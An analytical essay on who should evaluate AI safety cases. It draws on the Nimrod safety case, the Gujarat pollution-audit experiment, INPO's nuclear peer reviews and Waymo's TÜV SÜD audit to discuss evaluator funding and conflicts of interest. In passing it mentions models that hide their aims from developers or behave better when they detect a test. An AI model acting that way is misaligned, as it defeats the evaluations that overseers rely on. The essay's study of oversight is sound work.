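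The comparison with a criminal trial can mislead, because there the prosecution must prove guilt, whereas Clymer and colleagues expect the developer to show that the chance of a catastrophe is below a set level, such as 0.1% over the period of use. The opponents therefore don't have to prove that the model is dangerous. If they show that one necessary step in the developer's argument is unsupported, the safety case fails, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

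They model the hearings on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. They single out four features: the members are outside experts, the public and other organisations can often take part, discussions that reveal no trade secrets go on the public record, and the committee holds a formal vote. The vote only advises the FDA, which makes the decision. The FDA's own reviewers, who have the company's trial data, usually present an analysis alongside the company's. Opponents of an AI model would need similar access to do the same.

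Clymer and colleagues want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case. They suggest that regulators pay capable red-teaming organisations and give other outside experts incentives to take part. This would also mean that the risk case's writers don't rely on the developer's money. Equal effort is hard to achieve when the developer's staff have worked on the model for months before the risk case's writers start.

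In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about the history, but we can learn little from it about the proposal by Clymer and colleagues, because the ministry rejected a new form of safety case and did not test whether a second document by opponents improves decisions. Their complaint that the proposal lacks detail is stronger, since Clymer and colleagues spend only a few paragraphs on it.

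### Who could write a risk case without inside access

Clymer and colleagues say more about who should pay the opponents than about what the developer must show them. Outsiders who had only the safety case and the public version of the model could still look for steps in the argument that do not follow and hazards that the developer left out. An outsider with BAE's reports could have found H73 without seeing an aircraft. But outsiders could not discover a failed test that the developer had omitted, or try the model without its safeguards.

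This affects how much a decision-maker should conclude when the opponents find nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that opponents would find it 80% of the time with full access but 20% of the time with only the public version. Assume also that neither group raises false alarms. If the group with full access finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2%. If the group with the public version finds nothing, it falls only to about 8%. A regulator that treated the second result like the first would underestimate the chance of a flaw by a factor of about four.

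The developer's employees could write the risk case, since they know about the failed tests. But the company controls their careers, which can keep a warning from reaching the regulator, as the example of Boeing's engineers shows. Haddon-Cave would have looked to the people who use and maintain the system. He endorsed a senior RAF commander's remark that aircrew and ground crew know most about how the aircraft operate and have the greatest personal interest in the aircraft being safe. For an AI model, the nearest equivalents are the contractors who review suspicious conversations and the engineers at companies that build products on the model. They see failures that no test has covered, although they usually know little about how the developer trained the model.

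It would be sensible for outsiders to write the risk case and for the regulator to consider the safety case only if the developer gave those outsiders access. They could interview employees and users in confidence. If the developer refused a request, the outsiders would record the refusal in the risk case, and the evaluators could treat the related claim as unsupported. Without a regulator, the developer would have to agree to these terms by contract.

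### Revoking approval

A risk case written before release can miss methods that nobody has invented yet. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that regulators approve a model for a limited period, called the deployment window, and reassess it before extending the period. Meanwhile, outside auditors would keep investigating whether the safety case still held. If new evidence invalidated the safety case, regulators would revoke the approval immediately.

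The Nimrod case shows why someone needs the power to revoke approval. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the ministry finished the safety case four months later and kept the aircraft flying. An auditor with the power to revoke approval could have insisted that the project team reassess H73 first, if somebody had told the auditor about the rupture.

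For an AI model, the evidence might be a new jailbreak, or an ability the model has gained from conversations with users. The auditors would need continuing access to usage records and safeguards, and a safety case specific enough to be proved wrong. If a developer has claimed that its filters stop 99 out of 100 dangerous requests, and the auditors find that they now stop 80, the claim has clearly failed. A claim that the filters are "robust" is much harder to test.

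Immediate revocation would also cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, so an auditor who expects an outcry may hesitate. Regulators could make the power easier to use by allowing smaller steps, such as withdrawing approval for one feature or one group of users.

### What AI researchers have left out

Feakins, Habli and Morgan agree with Haddon-Cave that safety cases can decline into paperwork, but their main criticism in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* is that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the engineering practice behind it. Engineers in older industries start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system, but most of the AI work they examined is meant to justify releasing a model that already exists. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development,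 and that tests such as the one for bird strikes are only part of the argument for its safety.

The Nimrod safety case had the same difficulty in an extreme form because it covered a design from the 1960s. McDermid and Kelly thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the case that someone should have written at the time. AI developers work much faster, but a team that starts writing a safety case just before release is also too late to change how the company trained the model. Under the older practice, the safety case would record, for example, why the developer kept certain biology papers in the training data.

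In the process that Feakins and his co-authors describe, the developer first tries to eliminate each hazard, then reduces whatever it cannot eliminate, and finally names someone to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. For example, a developer that cannot remove all dangerous biology from its training data might train the model to refuse certain requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and make a named manager answerable for the remaining risk. The company tracks all this in a hazard log, which lists each hazard and the action it requires. Such records protect people only if those who sign read them, as BAE's list of open hazards shows.

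They also find gaps in the arguments. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. They also ask why a badly specified goal should count as a hazard only when it could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which is Clymer and colleagues' threshold for catastrophe.

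Some of their advice is less convincing. They oppose Clymer and colleagues' recommendation to turn safety case guidelines into fixed rules, because safety cases are supposed to be flexible. But a rule against signing off a safety case with unclassified hazards would have blocked the Nimrod's. They also note that if a model might end human civilisation, the severity seems infinite, so even a tiny probability gives an infinite risk. They suggest avoiding this problem with the British test of gross disproportion, but if the risk were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate.

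Their own example is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the top claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Haddon-Cave worried about this kind of starting point. Habli had warned, in an earlier article with Kelly, that such diagrams can create an "illusion of truth". He and his co-authors use this one to help developers find gaps. The diagram covers two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that hides its own aims from its developers. They say there are many others, so anyone writing a risk case against it could begin by asking for those.

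## Who chooses and pays the evaluator: the Gujarat audit experiment

Nobody can tell from the Nimrod crash alone how much QinetiQ's reliance on its customer for business harmed its work. Measuring such an effect requires many audits, a way to check them, and some auditors whom the audited company neither chose nor paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues arranged all three with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and reported the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

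### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court introduced private pollution audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. A factory likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons. The auditor measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, then sent a report to the factory and the regulator. On paper, the rules were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. An audit firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports.

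Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, would cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors and factory owners said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement, and its review of them was mostly a formality.

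### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions and ran through 2009 and 2010. A lottery assigned 233 factories to new terms and left the other 240 under the old ones.

Under the new terms, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not switch to a more lenient one. They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that this could happen but not where or when.

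In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, measured by comparing their readings with the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average payment the same. Near the end of that year, the colleges also took readings at some factories under the old terms, which the auditors of those factories did not expect.

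### What happened to the reports and the pollution

At the factories under the old terms, about 56% of the colleges' readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors reported that nearly 85% were. So the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new terms, this share fell by 23 percentage points, to about 5%.

The readings for chimney dust suggest how auditors cheated. Under the old terms, they reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of factories. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. The auditors had apparently made up numbers low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. Some still did so under the new terms, when auditors put 39% of factories in that range and the colleges found 14%.

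In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms. The researchers compared each of these firms with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new terms. More honest auditors volunteering for the new terms therefore does not explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new terms (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The result depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old terms. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

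The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They were the most likely to be punished if an auditor reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had been unable to punish anyone.

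### Which changes made the difference

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, the higher flat fee and the repeat readings together, so the lottery cannot show how much each contributed. They thought the sample too small to test each one separately. Pay for accuracy started a year later, and reported pollution under the new terms then rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old terms. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, although something else could have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that repeat readings also helped, since auditors under the old terms became more accurate after the colleges had visited one of their factories.

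Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If auditors received a higher fee without any checks, they could keep the extra money or pass it back to the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some checks. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. A government that set up a central pool without the repeat readings could not cite the Gujarat results as evidence that its scheme would work.

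### How far a chimney reading resembles a safety case

The colleges could check an auditor's work because a second team could take another reading at the same place on the chimney and compare the numbers. Some of the evidence in an AI safety case can be checked the same way. If an evaluator reports that a model answered 12 out of 100 laboratory questions correctly, a second team with the same version of the model can repeat the test. But no instrument can check the step from that score to the claim that the model would not help a novice much, and two honest evaluators might disagree about it. Paying them by how closely they matched a third evaluator would reward them for agreeing, whether or not they were right.

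Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution and often chose not to. AI evaluators face a harder problem. It is difficult to know whether their results reveal much about how a model behaves outside the test, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Better incentives can make evaluators report what they find, but they don't improve the tests. Factories also knew their audit dates in advance and could clean up for the day, and some evaluators similarly worry that models behave better when they detect a test. Unannounced visits solve this problem for factories, but evaluators have no equally simple way to hide a test from a model.

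Random checks also deter cheating less when there are few reports. If each report has a one in five chance of a repeat check, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.8^10), while an AI evaluator who falsifies two has a 36% chance. With so few frontier models, repeating part of every evaluation would make more sense. An evaluator also needs time to learn a developer's systems, so frequent random reassignment would waste effort. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors and suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

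### What changed after Enron

American lawmakers chose a different remedy after Enron collapsed. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had ignored signs of fraud while earning millions from consulting. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit body to decide who may audit public companies, investigate auditors and fine them. The act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audited, and in 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules restricting such work and requiring its disclosure. Three former chairmen of the Commission wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. The reforms dealt with consulting fees and weak supervision but left companies paying for their own audits. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues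 knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

### How AI evaluators earn their money

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and has reviewed Anthropic's accounts of its own risks, takes no payment from AI companies. It relies mainly on donations and gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote earlier in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

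Donors have given METR much more money as interest in outside evaluation has grown. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropists. Its *Updates* reported in August 2026 that METR had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Donors may pay such commitments over several years, so the figures do not show how much METR's annual budget has grown.

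METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models and for large amounts of free computing. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that both give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Access can matter as much as money, because an evaluator that cannot get more time has to test less, whoever pays its staff. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release but received four. The AEF-1 standard says that evaluators often need at least 20.

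Other evaluators charge the developers. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive a fair market price for their work, at least until a better system exists. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Epoch AI's *Support us* says that the research group gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with companies such as Google.

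Vals AI, a for-profit company founded in 2024, also charges model developers for testing. It has raised $40 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and its revenue has grown eightfold since 2025, according to Inc. Russia. Its co-founder, Rayan Krishnan, compares the arrangement to students paying to sit the SAT, the American college entrance test. But Vals has far fewer possible clients than the organisation that runs the SAT, so losing a large developer could hurt it much more than losing one student would hurt that organisation. On the other hand, businesses use Vals's results to choose models, and would have little reason to do so if they thought it was lenient.

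Accenture's position is closest to Arthur Andersen's. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff from Accenture, a consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators. Accenture already had a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to other companies. NPR found that the companies' press releases did not mention the possible conflict of interest. The conflict could matter even if Accenture falsified nothing, because it might choose the milder of two reasonable descriptions of a problem to avoid upsetting a partner.

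### Shares, friendships and the next job

Even if an evaluator takes no money from developers, its staff may own shares in them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators hire from AI companies, whose employees usually cannot sell their shares for some time. Someone with $2 million in shares would lose $40,000 if a critical report reduced the developer's value by 2%. Apollo bars people with a financial interest in a company from helping to evaluate it. In a small organisation, this rule may exclude the person who understands the model best. For the same reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* bans shareholdings only for lead auditors.

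Many evaluators used to work for developers. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she started METR (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists an economist whose previous job was at OpenAI. METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff, and that people working on one evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before AI, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

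Staff who used to work for a developer have useful knowledge about where problems might be, but staff who hope to join one have a reason to be lenient while evaluating it. A waiting period before they can join a developer reduces that temptation. It also makes jobs at the evaluator less attractive, and AI companies' high pay is already an obstacle to recruitment, according to Barnes. Business Standard reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even after raising more money. Evaluators could use some of their funding to pay departing staff during the waiting period.

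The Gujarat results are mildly encouraging here, because the same firms reported more honestly when the terms of their work changed. Some researchers had argued that auditors cannot psychologically stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. But the Gujarat auditors spent about three days a year at each factory, while an embedded evaluator may spend months working beside the developer's staff.

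### Developer fees

Fees are the easiest arrangement to set up, and they make the company that creates a risk pay for checking it. But a developer can stop hiring an evaluator that criticises it. Apollo's ban on payment by results does not prevent this, because the developer can pay the agreed fee and hire a different evaluator the next year.

Fees are much less of a problem when the company paying them does not choose who receives them, as with Britain's nuclear regulator. Evaluators' need for a good reputation is a weaker defence of fees. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices, but this had not stopped widespread false reporting.

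### Government grants

A government can pay evaluators without asking developers for money, and some already do. METR lists Britain's AI Security Institute among its funders. But governments also want their AI industries to grow, and a minister who dislikes a report can cut the next grant. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and does not want to hold back an industry that is driving the economy. An evaluator that relied on his administration's funding would have reason to be careful about calling for delays.

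Governments could reduce this pressure by awarding multi-year grants through a body that ministers do not control. Evaluators could also take money from more than one country. This protects them from a single angry minister, but not from broad political support for faster development.

### Philanthropy

Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support a large system of outside evaluation. METR's recent fundraising suggests that donors can support at least one evaluator well, but it does not show that they would support ten or keep giving if public interest in AI safety declined.

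Donors can have conflicts of interest too. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that some of METR's money came from organisations linked to Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose foundation holds shares in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that he gains nothing personally from the shares, and the head of Coefficient Giving, one of the organisations Bass named, said it had not received them. METR's published list of supporters, which is incomplete, includes neither Coefficient Giving nor the foundation.

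Whether or not this allegation is true, METR's ban on donations from developers' employees does not by itself cover outside shareholders, who may also benefit from a favourable report. Evaluators could publish every large donor's holdings in AI companies and limit how much any one donor gives. A donor who provides a small share of the budget would have less influence, though finding more donors takes time that staff could spend on evaluations.

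### A pooled levy

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. A company with $19 billion to $100 billion of such spending a year would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would select and pay the evaluators instead of the developer doing so. It would also rotate evaluators and give them a protected way to report interference.

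This is the closest of the four to the Gujarat reform, but the experiment did not test a levy. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so factories under the new terms did not have to pay for their own audits. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, bring the founding companies together and provide the initial funding. Companies that otherwise disagree may still share an interest in lenient evaluators, and in a voluntary scheme any of them could stop paying. They might also argue about which data centres count as spending on general-purpose AI.

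A law could prevent companies from withdrawing by making the payments compulsory. Putting outsiders on the fund's board would make it harder for the companies to control appointments together. Even a voluntary fund would stop a single company from dismissing its own evaluator. The fund would still need something like the engineering colleges to check the evaluators' work, because randomly assigned evaluators can still be careless.

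Developers could try the idea before anyone passed a law. For each new model, the fund would choose one evaluator and the developer another. Both would get the same access and time, and both would publish their reports. With only a few frontier models a year, it would take a long time to tell whether the evaluators chosen by developers were more lenient on average. But if one evaluator reported a serious danger and the other did not, the developer would have to explain the difference before release.

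## Industry bodies and certification companies as evaluators

An industry can also set up its own body to check its members. American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential inquiry had concluded that plants had to do more than follow the government's rules, and had urged the industry to write and enforce higher standards itself.

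Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since. INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, according to its chapter in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published in May 2026. Most of the budget comes from dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors a member has. The members' chief executives sit on INPO's board. A council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry advises the board but does not govern.

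### How INPO evaluates a plant

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) examines how well people run a plant, but does not review safety cases. It uses standards that it writes with the industry and that often require more than the law does. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes teams of 15 to 20 people, some of them reactor operators and other specialists from rival utilities. They look at maintenance, engineering, radiation protection and training, and watch the plant's operators handle emergencies in a simulator. INPO has since changed the format, but a team still visits each plant about every two years, and INPO's staff monitor the plant's data between visits.

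INPO expected the industry to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. These peers do the same jobs at their own plants, so they can recognise poor work that a government inspector might miss. But they also know that colleagues from other plants will soon inspect theirs, which could make them lenient.

After each full evaluation, INPO rated the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety) and told the chief executive the number privately. The utility then had to commit to specific repairs or changes, and the next evaluation team checked whether they had worked.

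INPO has no legal power to make a utility do anything. If a member does not respond, INPO's chief executive can raise the matter with the member's chief executive and then with its board. The last step is to suspend the company's membership. INPO had never done so by 2007, but it warned that suspension would make it harder for a utility to get insurance. The utilities set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited to insure one another against property damage and lost power. It can read INPO's reports, and a bad evaluation can raise what a member pays even if the public never hears about it.

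### What the public does not see

The public usually does not hear about it, because INPO and its members keep the reports confidential. INPO argues that staff speak more freely in private, and that a company facing public criticism would become defensive and do only what the law required. GAO, Congress's audit office, examined this arrangement in *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). The NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's reports, but they could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them.

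GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. However, about 12 times in two years the NRC had decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. In one case, plants had set a type of pressure relief valve incorrectly, which could disable a safety system. INPO's warning went only to the utilities, whereas an NRC notice would have been public. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its own notices whether or not INPO had done so.

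If the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) learns that a plant has broken federal rules, it must make sure someone tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But a plant can comply with every rule and still get a poor INPO rating, and people who live nearby have no way of finding out what the rating is.

### The Peach Bottom shutdown

INPO warned Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for more than two years before the NRC shut it down. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the board of the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric. The company's president forwarded it to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin, 1988). INPO's evaluators had found declining performance in December 1984. They returned a year later, sooner than usual, and rated the plant 5. The company's managers were so defensive at the meeting afterwards that INPO sent the chief executive a special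 letter. In October 1986 the evaluators saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4. The company had drawn up an improvement programme in 1985 in response to INPO and the NRC. It drew up a broader one after meeting NRC officials in August 1986, and reorganised its nuclear management at the end of that year.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely, as it later explained in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Pate's summaries of the earlier visits mention poor supervision and bad attitudes among the operators but not sleeping, so INPO's teams had probably missed it. The NRC had also criticised the plant's management in 1986.

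After the shutdown, INPO put more pressure on the company. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements were unlikely to last because the company had not changed how it managed nuclear plants. The evaluators rated the plant 5 again in September. The company at first refused to show INPO its internal investigation, but after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts, it let an INPO manager read the interview records at its headquarters. Witnesses described operators playing video games in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

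Philadelphia Electric's president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February 1988, after INPO's criticism had become public, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. He faced other pressures besides INPO's letter. The state's governor had just asked for public hearings on the company's management, and the shutdown was expensive. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that it eventually cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine.

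INPO had recognised early that Philadelphia Electric's management was at fault, and had told the people who could have changed it. They tried to improve the plant, but Austin admitted that their changes had not dealt with the causes of the operators' behaviour by the time the NRC closed the plant. The case also weakens INPO's argument for secrecy, since the company's managers were defensive for years even though almost nobody outside the industry knew about the ratings.

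### Why self-regulation worked

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, considers INPO a surprising success and calls its method "communitarian regulation". In his view, the utilities behaved as a community with shared standards, and each had reason to care how the others ran their plants because they believed one company's accident would hurt them all. It also helped that utilities seldom competed directly for customers and that the NRC could step in if peer pressure failed.

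The industry's record did improve. INPO reported in 2007 that automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical plant had fallen from six a year in the early 1980s to none. But INPO was judging its own work, and utilities were also replacing equipment and answering to a stricter regulator. INPO's ratings could also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers found severe corrosion in the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. INPO called this a defining moment for the industry, yet by its own account it had given no plant a 5, its lowest rating, for more than a decade before 2007.

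### Shared fate among AI developers

Nuclear utilities had good reason to think they would suffer for one another's mistakes. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, points out that the Fukushima accident in Japan halted an expected revival of nuclear power in America. American law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident. Jack Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, thinks the utilities founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them realise they were in effect insuring each other.

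AI developers are in a similar position in one respect, because governments might restrict all of them if one company's model helped someone kill thousands of people. But they do not have to pay for each other's accidents, and a company might gain customers when a rival has a smaller scandal. An industry body would therefore find it easier to get support for preventing catastrophes than for fixing everyday faults.

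New nuclear companies may resemble AI developers more than the old utilities do. Many come from Silicon Valley, depend on investors and have designs to protect. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. In *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive, said INPO was drawing up confidentiality agreements with some reactor developers so that it could talk to them. Most of these companies have never run a reactor, so they may join later, when an accident at another company would hurt them more.

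### Competition and the regulator

INPO has survived competition between some of its members, which began after governments opened up electricity markets. These utilities still share safety information, and INPO's members agree not to use it for commercial advantage. It probably helps that a utility gains little by learning how a rival maintains its pumps. But an AI developer might learn how to train a better model by reading about a rival's failed tests and fixes. There are also only a few frontier developers, so nearly every peer reviewer would work for a direct competitor.

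Peer pressure was not enough at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, even though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also regulated it. AI companies in the United States have no federal regulator that licenses their models, so an industry body could embarrass a careless member, but one that didn't mind could carry on.

A successful industry body can also lead the regulator to do less. In 1981 the NRC carried out ten special inspections of how plants were managed. It then cut these to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC's current chair, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer plant inspections by arguing that the industry's safety culture is very strong. If AI developers set up an industry body before a regulator exists, they could use it as an argument against creating one, although INPO's history suggests INPO needed a regulator.

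### Self-driving cars and the UL 4600 standard

Makers of self-driving cars are already writing safety cases for AI systems. In 2020, Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation now called UL Standards & Engagement, published a standard for them, UL 4600. It lists what a safety case should cover without requiring any particular technology. The organisation explains that the standard does not set a pass mark for safety or an acceptable level of risk. A company could therefore follow UL 4600 in full and still conclude that its car was not safe enough to release.

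A company that claims to follow ANSI/UL 4600 needs both a self-assessment and an independent assessment. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team examine the technical argument. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial 2021 guide by one of the standard's main contributors, the independent assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and that each claim can be traced to its evidence. UL later revised the rules on external and independent assessment in the standard's second edition, published in March 2022.

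The guide explains that the assessor must be independent but need not come from outside the company. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* also reports that a company's employee may carry out the assessment. This is similar to internal review in the nuclear industry, except that no regulator reads the safety case afterwards. The assessor reports how far the company has met the standard, and the company does not have to show the safety case to anyone else.

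Even a check for completeness can be useful. It should have caught the Nimrod safety case, which left a long list of hazards open. But suppose a carmaker claims its car will stop for pedestrians at night and cites 10,000 simulated trips. An assessor checking for traceability would confirm that the simulations exist and support the claim on paper. Somebody still has to ask whether the simulated pedestrians wore dark clothes or stepped out from behind parked vans, and UL 4600 leaves most of that questioning to the developer's own experts.

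### What TÜV SÜD checked at Waymo

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, brought in TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to assess some of its programmes. Waymo (2024) announced that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its programme for working with police and firefighters. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) reported that TÜV SÜD had also audited the programme that produces its safety case and the one in which staff remotely give extra information to cars that are stranded or cannot determine how to proceed.

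For the safety case, the auditors read Waymo's policies on how to make claims, find evidence and manage the process. They interviewed staff to check that people followed those policies. Waymo says the auditors found that the programme met all the guidance in a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for arguments of this kind. Waymo does not mention UL 4600.

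TÜV SÜD was therefore checking how Waymo produces and manages its safety case. Waymo does not claim that the auditors judged whether the argument was right or whether the cars were safe enough. A company with good procedures should make fewer mistakes, but it can follow all of them and still overlook a hazard.

Waymo calls the audit "a fundamental part of our safety strategy" but does not say who commissioned it or paid for it. Waymo probably did both. Its announcement includes the auditors' favourable conclusions and a short account of their work, but no list of weaknesses or explanation of how they reached those conclusions. A reader cannot tell whether TÜV SÜD found nothing wrong or found problems that Waymo then fixed.

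Waymo's head of safety best practices says the company has also spent years helping to shape the industry's best practices, so it may have influenced the kind of guidance it was later judged by. INPO's members likewise help write their own standards. Practitioners know what is realistic to require, but they may leave out a requirement that none of them can meet.

Certification companies have an advantage over small AI evaluators because they work for many industries. TÜV SÜD could survive losing Waymo as a client, while a nonprofit with three possible clients might not survive losing one of them. But certifiers work best when they have a detailed standard to apply, and frontier AI has no settled standard for what a good safety case contains.

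### Three private bodies for AI

Frontier AI has at least three private bodies that might take on part of this work. Unlike INPO, none of them visits every company, grades it and returns to see whether it has improved. None appears to review developers' safety cases regularly either.

The Frontier Model Forum most resembles INPO in its membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and its member companies fund it. It publishes shared technical guidance, such as its report on third-party assessment, but does not grade its members' models. If it started grading them, it would need to be careful about also speaking for the industry. INPO does not promote nuclear power publicly or politically because it thinks doing so would damage its credibility.

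The AI Evaluator Forum brings together organisations that test models. It produced the AEF-1 standard, which covers the conditions evaluators need, such as enough time and access. A reader of a test report could use the standard to judge whether the developer had rushed the evaluators, but it would not help much in deciding whether a good test result supports the developer's conclusion.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, whose staff worked on *Frontier AI Auditing*, studies how outside auditors should examine AI companies and what standards they should use. Auditing is the closest of the three subjects to reviewing a safety case, because an auditor checks a developer's claims as well as its models. But others still have to carry out the audits, and developers have to agree to them.

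### What an industry committee would need

Clymer and colleagues suggest an industry committee as a possible evaluator of safety cases. A committee of chief executives, like INPO's board, would be a poor choice because its members would be deciding when their competitors could release products. They might go easy on each other, expecting the same in return, or find reasons to delay a rival's release.

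The National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which accredits training programmes at nuclear plants, is a better model. INPO's staff and industry peers visit the plant, but the board is separate and decides whether to accredit the programme. Five members sit on each case, and at most two may come from utilities. Some of the others come from universities or from training in other industries, and the NRC can nominate people too. The board can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

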